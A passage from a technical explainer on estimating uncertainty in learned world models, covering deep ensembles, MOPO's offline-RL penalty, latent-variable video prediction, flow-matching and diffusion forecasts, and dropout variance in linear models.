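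Every member trains on the whole dataset, in its own random order. Bagging, an older technique, gives each member a random resample of the data that contains only about 63% of the distinct examples, and it made the results worse. The original method also includes optional training on slightly altered inputs, which helped on only some datasets.

For M members (five by default), the combined forecast has

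μ* = (1/M) Σₘ μₘ

σ*² = (1/M) Σₘ (σₘ² + μₘ²) − μ*².

Rearranging the second formula gives the law of total variance again:

σ*² = (1/M) Σₘ σₘ² + (1/M) Σₘ (μₘ − μ*)².

Here the within-model part is the average of the noise variances the members predict, and the between-model part is the variance of their mean predictions, which measures their disagreement. If three networks predict a car's position in ordinary traffic as 3.9, 4.0 and 4.1 metres, each with a standard deviation of 0.5, the within-model part is 0.25 and the between-model part is less than 0.01. For a car standing sideways, the same networks might predict 1, 4 and 7 metres with the same standard deviation. The within-model part is still 0.25, but the between-model part rises to 6.

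### Why scarce data leaves members apart

A linear model with two weights illustrates the mechanism. Let the forecast be w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and suppose x₂ is zero in every training example. For instance, x₂ might mark sideways cars, which would be absent from ordinary traffic. The gradient of the squared error with respect to w₂ is proportional to x₂, so it is zero throughout training. Training brings w₁ to the same value in every member but leaves w₂ at its random starting value. The members' forecasts therefore agree exactly when x₂ is 0, but when x₂ is 1 their variance equals the variance of the starting values of w₂.

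If x₂ is non-zero in one example out of 10,000, training does change w₂, but slowly, because that example contributes little to the average gradient. Members that stop training early will still differ on it. (Weight decay would pull w₂ to zero in every member, and they would agree without having any data. Disagreement can fail in other ways too.)

In a deep network, all inputs share the same weights, so the data does not leave individual weights untouched this neatly, but training can still end at many different sets of weights. In *Deep Ensembles*, Fort, Hu and Lakshminarayanan (2019) trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 small photographs in ten classes. When two networks started from different weights, their final weights were nearly at right angles to each other, meaning they had almost nothing in common. The networks reached similar accuracy but gave different labels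 to many images. Copies of one network saved at different points in its training agreed much more.

Fort and colleagues then generated variants of a single trained network in four ways, including dropout. The variants' predictions stayed close to the original network's, even when their weights were some distance from its weights. Pushing the variants further apart made them less accurate, whereas separately trained networks disagreed much more at the same accuracy. The gap was wider for harder problems and more powerful networks.

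On photographs of house numbers, which belong to none of the training classes, the predictions of separately trained networks diverged by 0.384 on average. The average was 0.153 for copies of a network saved during one training run and 0.155 for variants made by moving the weights in random directions. Two methods that fit a bell curve around the trained weights gave 0.087 and 0.034. Fort and colleagues reported no dropout figure for this measurement.

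Their explanation is that the training loss has many separate low regions, each corresponding to a different function. On a straight line between two trained networks, the loss rises and then falls. Curved paths of low loss do connect them, but the predictions change along the way, so networks with equal loss can compute different functions. Training from different random starting weights leads to different regions. The random order of the examples also contributed to the differences between networks, but less than the starting weights did. Dropout explores only the surroundings of one region, a weakness of approximate Bayesian methods that Henaff and colleagues had acknowledged.

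An ensemble can also understate epistemic uncertainty, but for the opposite reason. In *Deep Ensembles from a Bayesian Perspective*, Hoffmann and Elster (2021) show that using an ensemble amounts to replacing the posterior with a few isolated points, one per member, and ignoring how far the posterior extends around each. They add a term for that extent, which always increases the estimate of epistemic uncertainty. Fort and colleagues likewise found that ensembles improved when each member was averaged over nearby variants.

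### Tests on unfamiliar data

Lakshminarayanan and colleagues trained ensembles and dropout networks on MNIST's handwritten digits and tested them on images of letters. No answer could be right, so a good classifier should spread its probability over all ten digits. The ensemble's predictions spread out quickly as the number of members grew. The dropout network's predictions changed much less as the number of masks grew, and for some letters it still gave one digit almost all the probability. The ensemble's members agreed most on the letter I, which looks like a 1. Classifiers trained on house numbers and tested on photographs of objects showed the same pattern.

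Adding networks to an ensemble also helped on familiar data. On ImageNet, a large set of photographs in 1,000 classes, one network had an error rate of 22.2%, five had 19.1% and ten had 18.7%. The negative log-likelihood fell from 0.959 to 0.809 and then 0.789. Compared with published dropout results on ten regression datasets, ensembles had the better log-likelihood on eight. But dropout had the lower root mean squared error on eight, so the ensembles' advantage came from their uncertainty estimates. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues attribute the ensembles' larger errors to training on the likelihood instead of squared error.

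In a larger comparison, *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) trained classifiers on ordinary data and tested them on data increasingly different from it. They distorted photographs in 16 ways, such as blurring, at five strengths each. In a dataset of 37 million online advertisements, they replaced more and more of the categories with random ones. The ensembles had ten members. The table gives the expected calibration error, which groups predictions by stated confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy. The upper quartile is the level that a quarter of the altered test sets exceeded.

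| Dataset | | Single network | Dropout | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | median | 0.127 | 0.034 | 0.037 |
| CIFAR-10 | upper quartile | 0.288 | 0.174 | 0.110 |
| ImageNet | median | 0.102 | 0.043 | 0.032 |
| ImageNet | upper quartile | 0.164 | 0.109 | 0.053 |
| Advertisements | median | 0.097 | 0.085 | 0.100 |
| Advertisements | upper quartile | 0.135 | 0.116 | 0.141 |

Dropout did about as well as the ensemble on moderately distorted images, but the ensemble was clearly better calibrated on severely distorted ones. The ensemble also had the best median Brier score on both image sets, 0.299 against dropout's 0.349 on CIFAR-10 and 0.667 against 0.754 on ImageNet. Doubling the width of a single network did not have the same effect, so the benefit did not come merely from having more weights. An ensemble of five networks already gave most of the benefit.

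The ensemble did not come first in every test. Dropout was better calibrated on the advertisements, and it had the better Brier score once more than 60% of the categories were random. On shifted MNIST digits, a different approximate Bayesian method beat both. Every method got worse as the data became less like the training data. On bacterial DNA from a mix of known and unknown species, the ensemble did best, but the predictions it made with at least 90% confidence were right less than 65% of the time.

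Gillis and Trappenberg, writing in 2026, still rate deep ensembles highest for both calibration and detecting out-of-distribution inputs, and rate dropout in the middle for both. They rate one group of methods that need less computation equal to ensembles on detection and slightly lower on calibration. These methods run a single network once and measure how unusual its internal features are compared with those of the training data. The top rating for ensembles rests largely on the 2019 comparison and another from 2020, so it is not new evidence. Gillis and Trappenberg also cite work in which the advantage of ensembles shrank once researchers calibrated each member properly, and they recommend comparing methods that use the same amount of computation.

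### What an ensemble costs

Training an ensemble of five networks takes five times the computation of training one, although the runs are independent and can happen at the same time. The ensemble also needs five times the storage. *Uncertainty Quantification for Deep Neural Networks* (Weiss and Tonella, 2022) rates the training effort as "minimal" for dropout and "high" for ensembles. At prediction time, the two methods need the same number of passes, since ten dropout masks and ten networks both require ten.

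The extra computation matters little for small models of a simulated robot, but even one run of a large video or weather model may require a lot. Sharing weights among members saves computation, but it can remove the differences that make an ensemble useful. Gillis and Trappenberg report that the members of a BatchEnsemble, which share most of their weights and differ only by small adjustments, made nearly identical predictions.

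### Disagreement as a reward for exploring

If disagreement shows where a model lacks data, a robot can use it to decide where to collect more. *Self-Supervised Exploration via Disagreement* (2019) trained several networks to predict the next state and rewarded the policy only for reaching states where their predictions differed. Training the networks on the data collected there reduced the disagreement, so the policy moved on to other states.

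Plan2Explore, which *Planning to Explore via Self-Supervised World Models* (2020) introduced, applies this idea to robots that see only camera images. One large model compresses each image into a short list of numbers and learns how that list changes over time. An ensemble of small networks then predicts the list one step ahead. *Reset-free Reinforcement Learning with World Models* (2024), which uses the same method, writes the reward as

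r(s) = (1/N) Σₙ Varₖ[f(s, θₖ)ₙ],

where θₖ are the weights of member k, f(s, θₖ) is its prediction and n runs over the N numbers in the list. This is the disagreement term of the combined variance, averaged over the outputs. Only the small networks exist in several copies, so the cost is modest.

The policy learns inside the large model, so it can head for states where the model predicts disagreement before visiting them. Across 20 simulated control tasks, Plan2Explore first explored without a task, then used what it had learned to solve tasks it had not trained on. It did better than earlier methods of this kind.

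Rewarding disagreement also keeps the policy from watching the swerving car forever, as it would if it were rewarded for the model's prediction error, which more data never removes. With enough data, every member of the ensemble predicts the mean, so the disagreement disappears and the policy moves on, even though the car is as unpredictable as before. *InDRiVE* (2025) uses the same reward to train a world model for driving. Its ensemble members predict probabilities for a set of categories. Training them does not alter the world model, so its representation can't change in ways that would artificially raise or lower the disagreement.

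### Uncertainty as a penalty on fixed data

When a policy has to learn from a fixed set of recordings, it can't go and collect the missing data, so the sign of the reward changes. Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, subtract the model's uncertainty from the reward:

r̃(s, a) = r(s, a) − λ u(s, a).

r is the reward that the model predicts for taking action a in state s, and λ sets the weight of the penalty, as in Henaff and colleagues' driving cost. The theory behind MOPO assumes that u is at least as large as the model's true error, measured as a distance between the predicted and real distributions of the next state. If λ is also large enough for the penalty to cover the reward lost to that error, a policy will earn at least as much in the real system as its penalised total in the model.

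A guarantee for the trained policy π̂ follows:

R(π̂) ≥ R(π) − 2λE(π) for every policy π.

R is a policy's true total reward, and E(π) is the total uncertainty over π's rollout in the model. Later steps count for less in both. The uncertainty counts twice because the model may underestimate π's reward by up to λE(π), and the penalty subtracts the same amount again. The model should be accurate for the behavior it was trained on, so π̂ should do about as well as whoever produced the recordings. It can do better if good actions exist slightly outside the recorded behavior.

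Nobody can compute the true error without knowing the real system, so MOPO replaces it with an estimate from an ensemble of networks that each output a mean and a variance:

u(s, a) = maxᵢ ‖σᵢ(s, a)‖.

The vector σᵢ contains the standard deviations that member i outputs, and ‖σᵢ‖ is its length. The members' means do not appear in this formula, so the penalty is the largest noise estimate of any member, not a measure of how much the members disagree. In the example of the sideways car, the three networks predicted 1, 4 and 7 metres, each with a standard deviation of 0.5. MOPO's penalty would be 0.5, the same as in ordinary traffic, where the networks agreed.

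Descriptions of MOPO often miss that its penalty uses the maximum of the ensemble members' variance outputs. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents the penalty in methods like MOPO as ensemble disagreement that excludes randomness in the environment. *Deep autoregressive density nets vs neural ensembles for model-based offline reinforcement learning* (2024) labels it "max aleatory", which fits the formula better. Yu and colleagues say they wanted to capture both aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty, and that their estimate has no theoretical guarantee. The maximum may reflect some epistemic uncertainty because the variance outputs are unconstrained far from the data, where one member may give a high value.

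On the D4RL benchmark, which consists of recordings of simulated robots, MOPO scored higher than the same method without a penalty on 11 of 12 datasets. It averaged 36.7 against 23.5, on a scale where 0 is random behavior and 100 is an expert's. But results varied a great deal between training runs, and on one dataset the penalty lowered the score from 56.0 to 23.7. In another test, MOPO used recordings of a simulated animal running to learn to make it jump while running. It scored 4,017 on average, compared with 2,971 without the penalty and 1,809 for the best recording.

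*Towards Optimism-Pessimism Trade-off in Model-based Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies MOPO's penalty to policies that start from recordings and later collect new data. The method trains a set of policies that weigh predicted reward against uncertainty differently, instead of fixing λ. It chooses among them according to the current state, so it can be cautious in some states and exploratory in others.

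### Comparing the penalties with the model's real errors

Lu, Ball and colleagues tested which penalty best tracks the model's prediction error in *Revisiting Design Choices in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2021). They trained policies without any penalty and selected those whose reward the model overestimated most. They then loaded each state and action from these policies' rollouts into the simulator and compared the simulator's next state with the model's prediction. A second test used recordings from policies other than the one that produced the training data. The table shows the rank correlation between each penalty and the true squared error, where 1 would mean that the penalty ranks all cases correctly. HalfCheetah and Hopper are simulated robots.

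| Penalty | HalfCheetah, other recordings | Hopper, other recordings | HalfCheetah, exploited model | Hopper, exploited model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest noise estimate (MOPO) | 0.78 | 0.71 | 0.58 | 0.73 |
| Largest gap between two members' means | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.58 | 0.75 |
| Standard deviation of the combined forecast | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.61 | 0.79 |

The standard deviation of the combined forecast, σ*, which includes both noise and disagreement, did best throughout, but by a small margin. All three penalties did worse on HalfCheetah when a policy had exploited the model, which is the case they are designed for. Two other, more complicated penalties, based on how likely one member's prediction is under the others, were much weaker, with correlations of 0.04 and −0.02 in that case.

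MOPO's penalty is a maximum over the ensemble's members, which tends to grow as members are added, so it needs a new λ for each ensemble size, while σ* changes little. Using σ* with one setting for every dataset and rollouts of 20 steps, Lu and colleagues reached an average score of 49.0, 43% higher than MOPO with settings tuned separately for each robot. Some of that gain probably comes from the longer rollouts and from adjusting λ automatically during training. An automatic search for the best settings on each dataset picked σ* or its square nine times out of twelve and MOPO's penalty three times.

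The penalties tracked the model's error more closely than distance from the training data. Lu and colleagues tested how well each penalty could identify the 10% of steps with the largest error and the 10% farthest from the training data. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the three penalties in the table scored 0.89 or 0.90 for error, but only 0.76 to 0.79 for distance. A model can predict accurately in a state far from its training data, and a policy benefits if the penalty is low there. For the same reason, a low penalty does not show that an input resembles the training data.

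These simulators are deterministic, so the same state and action always lead to the same next state. A network's noise estimate can then reflect only its own errors, which helps explain why MOPO's penalty works nearly as well as disagreement. On the highway, the penalty would also apply whenever another driver might turn either way, however many examples the model had seen.

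## Sampling several futures from a latent variable

Each ensemble member's noise estimate describes a bell curve around one centre. For the car that will swerve to −1 or +1, the best-fitting bell curve has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. The variance is right, but the curve is highest at 0, where the car will never be. Its density is 0.40 there and 0.24 at each of the two possible outcomes. A planner that has to choose a side for overtaking needs a separate prediction for each outcome.

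Sampling a latent variable z several times produces several forecasts, each showing a single outcome. After training, some values of z lead to a swerve to the left and others to a swerve to the right. Each forecast can also be consistent, with the car, its shadow and the gap behind it all on the same side, which a separate variance for every pixel cannot express. Akan (2022) argues in *Stochastic Future Prediction in Real World Driving Scenarios* that a self-driving car has to cover all of these possibilities to make safety-critical decisions. Dropout masks and ensembles do not produce such distinct forecasts on their own, because networks trained on squared error still predict an average.

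### Learning what the random input should represent

Training is difficult because each recording shows only one of the possible futures. A randomly drawn z contains no information about the recorded future, so a model trained to match that future minimizes its squared error by ignoring z and predicting the average of the possible futures.

The variational approach adds a second network, the encoder, which sees the recorded future during training. Babaeizadeh, Finn and colleagues (2017), in *Stochastic Variational Video Prediction*, used it to build SV2P, by their account the first latent-variable model to predict several frames of real-world video. A training step works as follows:

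1. The encoder takes the whole video, including the frames to be predicted, and outputs a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for each of the 64 numbers in z.
2. Training draws z = μ + σε, where ε is standard bell-curve noise. Because z is a smooth function of μ and σ, gradients can pass back to the encoder.
3. The predictive model takes the past frames and z, and predicts the future frames.
4. Gradient descent adjusts both networks to lower the loss

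reconstruction error + β · KL(q(z | past, future) ‖ p(z)).

Here q is the encoder's distribution over z, KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, and p(z) is the prior, which in SV2P is a standard normal distribution for each number in z. At prediction time, the model samples z from the prior instead of using the encoder.

The reconstruction term favors an encoder that puts information about the future into z. The KL term keeps the encoder's distribution near the prior, so values drawn from the prior resemble those the model trained on. Without the KL term, the encoder could copy the entire future into z, and the model would fail on values sampled from the prior.

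The KL term penalizes information carried by z. In the swerving example, encoding the side in z adds at least log 2, or about 0.69, to the KL term on average, and knowing the side reduces the squared error from 1 to 0. With β = 1, using z can therefore lower the total loss from 1 to about 0.69. With β = 3, the penalty is at least 2.08, which exceeds the reduction of 1 in squared error. The loss is then lowest when the model ignores z and predicts the average, a failure that researchers call posterior collapse.

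The variational loss also has a basis in probability. If β is 1 and the reconstruction error is the negative log-probability of the recorded future given z, the loss is an upper bound on the negative log-probability of that future under the whole model. Calculating that probability exactly would require averaging over every possible z, so training lowers the bound instead. Because the log-probability is a proper scoring rule, the ideal solution has the right outcomes in the right proportions. Real training can fall short because the bound may be loose, the networks are limited and β is often not 1.

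### A fixed prior and a learned one

Babaeizadeh and colleagues first tested SV2P on four-frame videos of a shape that moves from the centre in one of eight directions. The first frame shows the shape's color and size but not its direction. A model that makes only one prediction predicted the average of all eight paths. In SV2P's samples, the shape moved only in the eight directions, although some samples blended two of them, apparently because the encoder's distributions for different directions overlapped. When the encoder produced z from the real future, the model always predicted the correct direction, so z had come to represent the direction.

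Ordinary training usually ended in posterior collapse. Early in training, the predictive model has not yet learned to use z, so putting information in z helps little, but the KL term already penalises it. The remedy was to train the predictive model with random z first, then train both networks without the KL term, and finally add the KL term with a slowly increasing weight. Across five runs of each procedure, ordinary training did slightly better on average than the single-answer model, but results varied widely between runs. The phased procedure consistently reached a much lower error. Training also led to collapse when the encoder was given only past frames, because its z could not contain anything new.

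On real videos of a robot arm making random movements, the single-answer model blurred the arm out, while SV2P's samples showed it moving in different directions. On average, the best of three samples was closer to the real video than the single-answer forecast. When SV2P was also given the arm's commands, most of the variation between samples disappeared. Some remained in how the pushed objects moved, which depends on friction and mass, which can't be seen in the images.

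*Stochastic Video Generation with a Learned Prior* (Denton and Fergus, 2018) introduces SVG, a model with two versions. In the first, a fixed prior supplies equally varied values of z at every step, even though most moments in a video are predictable. The second instead uses a learned prior, a network that reads the frames so far and outputs a mean and standard deviation for the next z. The KL term compares the encoder with this learned prior, which trains the prior to predict how much new information the next frame will bring. The prior's standard deviation is therefore a forecast of uncertainty that is available before sampling.

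The main test used handwritten digits that move in straight lines and bounce off the edges of the frame at a random speed and angle. Denton and Fergus ran the learned prior on 500 videos with different digits following the same paths. Over 100 steps, its standard deviation rose when a digit hit an edge.

They also checked whether the model produced outcomes at the right frequencies, which few studies of video prediction do. The true distribution of velocities was known because the videos came from a simulation. They sampled many videos, located the digit in each frame and calculated its velocity. Before a collision, the samples had nearly the same velocity. Afterwards, the velocities spread roughly uniformly over a range, and later collisions reshaped this distribution. It matched the true distribution for many steps. This is strong evidence that latent sampling can get both the outcomes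 and their proportions right, although it comes from an easy case with unlimited training videos and test videos of the same kind.

SVG also trained in a single phase. Denton and Fergus attribute this to its encoder, which outputs a new distribution for every frame, whereas SV2P's outputs one for the entire video. The learned prior had no clear advantage over the fixed one on videos of people walking, boxing or waving, perhaps because those videos do not alternate so sharply between predictable and unpredictable moments.

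### Training against a discriminator

Variational samples can still be blurry. The reconstruction error treats pixels as independent once z is known, so the model averages over whatever z doesn't capture. In SVG's forecasts of the robot videos, for example, a jar blurred when the arm touched it.

Adversarial training replaces the pixel-by-pixel comparison with a discriminator, a network that learns to tell real videos from generated ones. The predictive model, called the generator in this setting, learns to produce videos that the discriminator classifies as real. If D(v) is the discriminator's estimate of the probability that video v is real, the discriminator maximises

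E[log D(real video)] + E[log(1 − D(generated video))]

and the generator minimises it. Blur gives a generated video away, so training pushes the generator towards sharp images.

The typical failure is mode collapse, in which the generator produces only a few of the possible futures. If every generated car swerves left, each video can still look real. Training often settles on a few outcomes, with different values of z giving nearly the same video, although in theory the discriminator would correct this by learning that only real cars swerve right and rewarding the generator for right swerves. Posterior collapse also makes z useless, but it usually produces a blurred average, whereas mode collapse produces a sharp forecast with no sign of the missing alternatives.

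*Stochastic Adversarial Video Prediction* (Lee, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) combined the two approaches in a model called SAVP. Part of its training takes z from an encoder and uses the reconstruction and KL terms, which makes z informative. The other part draws z from the prior, as in real forecasting, which purely variational training never does. Each part has its own discriminator to score the videos it produces.

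Lee and colleagues measured realism by showing people a real and a generated video and asking them to pick out the generated one. They collected 1,000 judgments per method, and perfect forecasts would fool people half the time. They measured diversity as the average distance between samples, using the internal features of an image classifier instead of raw pixels. On robot videos without commands, a purely adversarial version fooled people most often but had low diversity. SAVP's realism was about halfway between that of the purely adversarial and purely variational versions, and its diversity was similar to the variational version's. On videos of human actions, SAVP was the most realistic method, but the variational version was considerably more diverse.

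A model's predictions can be too varied. When the robot's commands were available, SAVP's closest samples were much less accurate than those of the variational version. Lee and colleagues suspect that SAVP was more random because it made too little use of the commands. Henaff and colleagues developed z-dropout for a related problem in their driving model.

Tests of realism and diversity can also miss samples that look realistic but occur at the wrong rates. Suppose cars swerve left and right equally often, but a model predicts a left swerve in nine samples out of ten. Every sample is realistic and the samples vary, but a planner that counts them will badly underestimate the risk on the right.

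### When the best of many samples counts

A real recording contains only one of the futures that could have followed, so it cannot show whether a model predicts each future in the right proportion. The studies of SV2P, SVG and SAVP all drew 100 samples for each test video and scored the one closest to the recording. Babaeizadeh and colleagues argue that this measures whether the real outcome is within the predicted range. They also found that noise alone does not produce a good score, because a competing model that generates videos pixel by pixel had noisier samples than SV2P, but its best of 100 was worse.

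The score can nevertheless reward the wrong proportions. Suppose a car swerves left 90% of the time and right 10% of the time, and a forecaster draws N samples that each go left with probability q. The chance that no sample matches the real direction is

0.9(1 − q)ᴺ + 0.1qᴺ.

For N ≥ 2, this is smallest when q/(1 − q) = 9^(1/(N−1)). Forecasting the true probability, q = 0.9, is therefore best only when N = 2.

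| Samples | Misses with q = 0.9 | Misses with q = 0.5 | Best q |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18% | 50% | 1 |
| 2 | 9% | 25% | 0.9 |
| 10 | 3.5% | 0.1% | 0.56 |
| 100 | 0.0003% | almost 0% | 0.51 |

The best strategy with one sample is always to predict the more common outcome, but with many samples it is to predict both about equally often, because once one sample swerves left, more left swerves don't improve the score. Continuous outcomes behave similarly. If a car's position follows a bell curve and there are many samples, the nearest sample has the lowest average squared error when the samples' standard deviation is √3, or about 1.7, times the true one. The CRPS would give that forecast a worse average score than one that matches the true distribution.

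Real videos can vary in so many ways that 100 samples cover only a small fraction of the possibilities, so more spread does not always help. SAVP's randomness lowered its scores when the commands were available. Lee and colleagues found that, without commands, the best sample from a more diverse model tended to be closer to the real video.

The result also depends on the measure of closeness. Of the methods compared, SV2P scored best on a measure based on squared error, even though its samples were visibly blurry.

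### The recurrent state space model

Video models feed entire predicted images back in as input. Training a controller takes less computation if the model predicts a compact summary of the scene instead. Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues (2018) introduced such a model, the recurrent state space model, in *Learning Latent Dynamics for Planning from Pixels*. Hafner's later Dreamer agents use it to train policies entirely on the model's predicted rollouts.

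The model's state at time t has two parts, a memory hₜ and a latent variable zₜ:

- memory: hₜ = f(hₜ₋₁, zₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁), where a is the action
- prior: zₜ ~ p(zₜ | hₜ)
- encoder: zₜ ~ q(zₜ | hₜ, xₜ), where x is the camera image

During training, the model samples zₜ from a distribution that the encoder computes using the real image. Other networks reconstruct the image and the reward from hₜ and zₜ, and a KL term penalizes differences between the prior and the encoder's distribution. The prior learns to predict that distribution without the image, much like SVG's learned prior. In a rollout there are no images, so the model draws zₜ from the prior, updates the memory with the policy's next action and repeats.

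The memory can preserve information over many steps, which would be difficult if the whole state were sampled anew at each step. The latent variable represents what the memory and action do not determine. In tests on simulated robots, the agent failed to learn without the latent variable, even though the simulators were deterministic. The camera images did not show the simulator's full state, so the next image could still be uncertain.

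DreamerV2 replaced the bell curves with 32 categorical variables of 32 possible values each, which can represent separate outcomes without blending them. DreamerV3 stops penalizing the KL term once it falls below a small threshold, so training doesn't remove the last information from z, which reduces the risk of posterior collapse. Neither change makes the spread of z a measure of whether the situation is familiar from training.

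### Diffusion, flow and noise-injected models

Newer models produce sharp samples without an encoder or a discriminator. A diffusion model starts from pure noise and removes it over many steps, guided by past observations. During training, it learns to remove noise added to real outcomes.

Flow matching does something similar with a path from noise to outcome. Training mixes a noise value ε with a real outcome y,

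yₜ = (1 − t)ε + ty,

and the network learns to predict the direction y − ε from yₜ, t and the past. To make a forecast, one starts with random noise at t = 0 and follows the predicted direction in small steps to t = 1.

The network trains on squared error, so it learns the average direction, but the final forecasts need not be averages. At the start of the swerving example, the sample is pure noise, unrelated to the side of the swerve, and the expected outcome is 0. If the mixture is at 0.5 halfway through, a swerve to +1 is more likely, and the expected outcome is 0.76. Following the average direction then moves the sample further to that side. Different starting noise therefore leads to different sharp outcomes, so the noise serves as the latent variable.

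A noise-injected model takes the past and a random vector and outputs a forecast in a single pass. Training draws two or more forecasts for each example and minimises the CRPS, as in FGN.

In *Demystifying Data-Driven Probabilistic Medium-Range Weather Forecasting*, Kossaifi, Kovachki and colleagues (2026) built diffusion, noise-injected and stochastic-interpolant versions of one weather model, ATLAS. A stochastic interpolant is related to flow matching and adds fresh noise along the path. They compared 56-member forecasts from 28 starting dates with those of GenCast, a diffusion model from Google DeepMind. The interpolant version scored better than GenCast for about the first week and was statistically indistinguishable from it after that. The diffusion version roughly equalled GenCast but was worse at predicting the height of the 500 hPa pressure level. The noise-injected version did worse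 than GenCast in the first two days and better around days eight to ten.

The noise-injected version took 3.3 seconds to predict six hours of weather on one graphics processor, compared with 88 for diffusion and 94 for the interpolant. But the spread of its forecasts was too small relative to their errors. Kossaifi and colleagues suggest that the CRPS term for closeness affects training more than the term that rewards spread.

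Models that produce realistic forecasts can still disagree about probabilities. For Hurricane Eta in 2020, most ATLAS tracks turned east after the storm reached Nicaragua, as the real storm did, while GenCast gave more weight to a westward path. One storm can't show which model's probabilities were better, so comparing them requires many cases.

### How often the samples cover the truth

Greenbury, Jersakova and colleagues made such a comparison in *Reliability of Probabilistic Emulation of Physical Systems* (2026) for emulators, which are learned models used in place of slow physical simulations. They trained flow-matching and noise-injected models on four simulated systems. Each model had about 80 million parameters and was trained for at most 94 GPU-hours. The flow-matching models worked on a compressed version of the data, as is common for large problems.

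The main measure was coverage, the share of real values that fall inside a stated interval. A 90% interval should contain the real value 90% of the time. The table covers forecasts of the next four time steps. It gives the spread-skill ratio and the average gap between stated and actual coverage for levels from 5% to 95%.

| System | Coverage gap, noise-injected | Coverage gap, flow matching | Spread-skill, noise-injected | Spread-skill, flow matching |
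|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spreading vortex | 0.04 | 0.02 | 1.07 | 1.31 |
| Rising smoke | 0.12 | 0.28 | 1.16 | 0.65 |
| Chemical patterns | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.67 | 0.57 |
| Quantum fluid | 0.04 | 0.24 | 0.92 | 0.44 |

The noise-injected models were clearly more reliable than the flow-matching models on rising smoke and the quantum fluid, and the two types were close on the other systems. The noise-injected models also needed only about 15 milliseconds per sample, compared with 650 to 715 for flow matching. Retraining with new random seeds and with new training data did not change the overall pattern.

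For rising smoke, the noise-injected model had a spread-skill ratio slightly above 1, which suggests too much spread, yet its intervals contained the true value too rarely. The ratio averages squared values over the whole field, so a few places with very wide spread can push it above 1 even when intervals elsewhere are too narrow.

Both the noise-injected and the flow-matching models became overconfident in rollouts. Averaged over 100 steps, the noise-injected models' 90% intervals contained the true value 87% of the time for the vortex but only 43% for chemical patterns. For flow matching, the figures were 65% for the vortex and 34% for chemical patterns. For rising smoke, coverage fell from 73% at the first step to 37% at the last with noise injection, and from 60% to 19% with flow matching.

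The compression explains much of flow matching's disadvantage. When Greenbury and colleagues trained flow matching on the uncompressed fields, its coverage was broadly comparable to the noise-injected models' coverage. Compressing the smoke data by a factor of 24 instead of 6 made flow matching's coverage worse. The noise-injected models mostly kept their coverage on compressed data, but their samples collapsed completely for the quantum fluid.

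Another experiment replaced the random vector with dropout masks and kept the CRPS training. The coverage gap shrank from 0.20 to 0.04 for chemical patterns but grew from 0.04 to 0.15 for the vortex, and the CRPS was worse on all four systems. With this training, a dropout mask works like a latent variable, because the loss directly adjusts the variation the mask causes to match real outcomes. The meaning of the spread therefore depends on both the training objective and the source of the randomness.

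The four simulators are deterministic, and the models received everything that determines the future except one unobserved detail of the quantum fluid. An ideal forecast would therefore have almost no spread. The spread the models learned must mostly reflect their own errors, which more data or training could reduce. Latent sampling can thus capture some epistemic uncertainty, but only where the training examples reveal the errors. The test cases covered the same range of conditions as the training cases, so the comparison does not show what happens outside that range.

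### Spread on an unfamiliar input

All of these samples come from one set of learned weights. Their spread describes how the outcome varies if those weights are right. The training loss constrains that spread only at inputs in the training data, and no term in the loss makes it widen for other inputs.

In a small model, the spread of the samples might be exp(v₁x₁ + v₂x₂), where x₂ is again 1 for a sideways car and 0 in every training example, so v₂ keeps its starting value. A starting value of 1 makes the spread for the sideways car 2.7 times what it would be with x₂ = 0, but a value of −1 makes it only 0.37 times as large, and the forecast then looks unusually certain. Separately trained copies would produce different spreads, but nobody could tell from a single model's samples that its spread is arbitrary. A learned prior has the same weakness, because its standard deviation is also the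 output of a network trained only on familiar videos.

Generative models can assign higher probability densities to unfamiliar images than to images like those they were trained on, so a high density does not show that an input is familiar. *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2018) reports this result for Glow, a model that can calculate the exact probability density of an image. After training on the CIFAR-10 photographs of animals and vehicles, Glow gave higher densities to photographs of house numbers than to CIFAR-10's own test images. Training on pictures of clothing and testing on handwritten digits led to the same reversal, and variational and pixel-by-pixel models shared the problem. However, a model trained on house numbers gave lower densities to CIFAR-10 images.

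An image can have high density without being typical. A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers. If each followed an independent standard bell curve, the image with the highest density would be all zeros, and its log-density would be about 1,536 higher than that of a typical draw. Random draws would almost never come close to it, because far more images lie farther out. House-number photographs are smoother and less varied than CIFAR-10 images, so they can similarly fall in a region of high density that contains few of the training images.

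These experiments measured the probability of an image, not the spread of forecasts made from it. Training does even less to make a predictive model detect an unfamiliar input, because the model learns only the probability of the future given the past, and its loss has no term for how common that past is.

In Henaff and colleagues' highway experiment, the model still needed the dropout penalty even with a latent variable. Plan2Explore likewise adds an ensemble to a recurrent state space model.

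## Whether dropout variance grows away from the training data

Using dropout variance as a warning assumes that it is low near the training data and higher elsewhere. Training with dropout lowers the variance at the training inputs, but no term in the loss raises it elsewhere. In the simplest kind of model, one can calculate exactly where it rises.

### A linear model

Take a forecast that is a weighted sum of its inputs, Σⱼ wⱼxⱼ. Dropout sets each input to zero with probability p and divides the inputs it keeps by 1 − p, so that the average output stays the same. The inputs drop out independently, so for fixed weights

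dropout variance = p/(1 − p) · Σⱼ (wⱼxⱼ)².

Dropout variance depends on the size of the input, not on its distance from the training data. Suppose a model has a single input x with a weight of 2, a dropout probability of 0.5 and no bias term. The variance is then 4x². If all the training data lie at x = −1 and x = +1, the variance is 4 at both points, 400 at x = 10 and zero at x = 0, midway between the training points.

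An exact Bayesian calculation also gives zero variance at the origin, because every line without a bias term passes through it, so the zero by itself is not evidence against dropout. Dropout and the exact calculation respond differently to more data. *Deep Insights*, a chapter of Gal's 2016 doctoral thesis, derives the weights that dropout training finds in linear regression. The table shows the variance at x = 1, right at the data, when that formula is applied to outcomes on the line y = 2x. The dropout rate is 0.5, and the noise variance and the weight's prior variance are both 1.

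| Training points | Exact Bayesian variance | Dropout variance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
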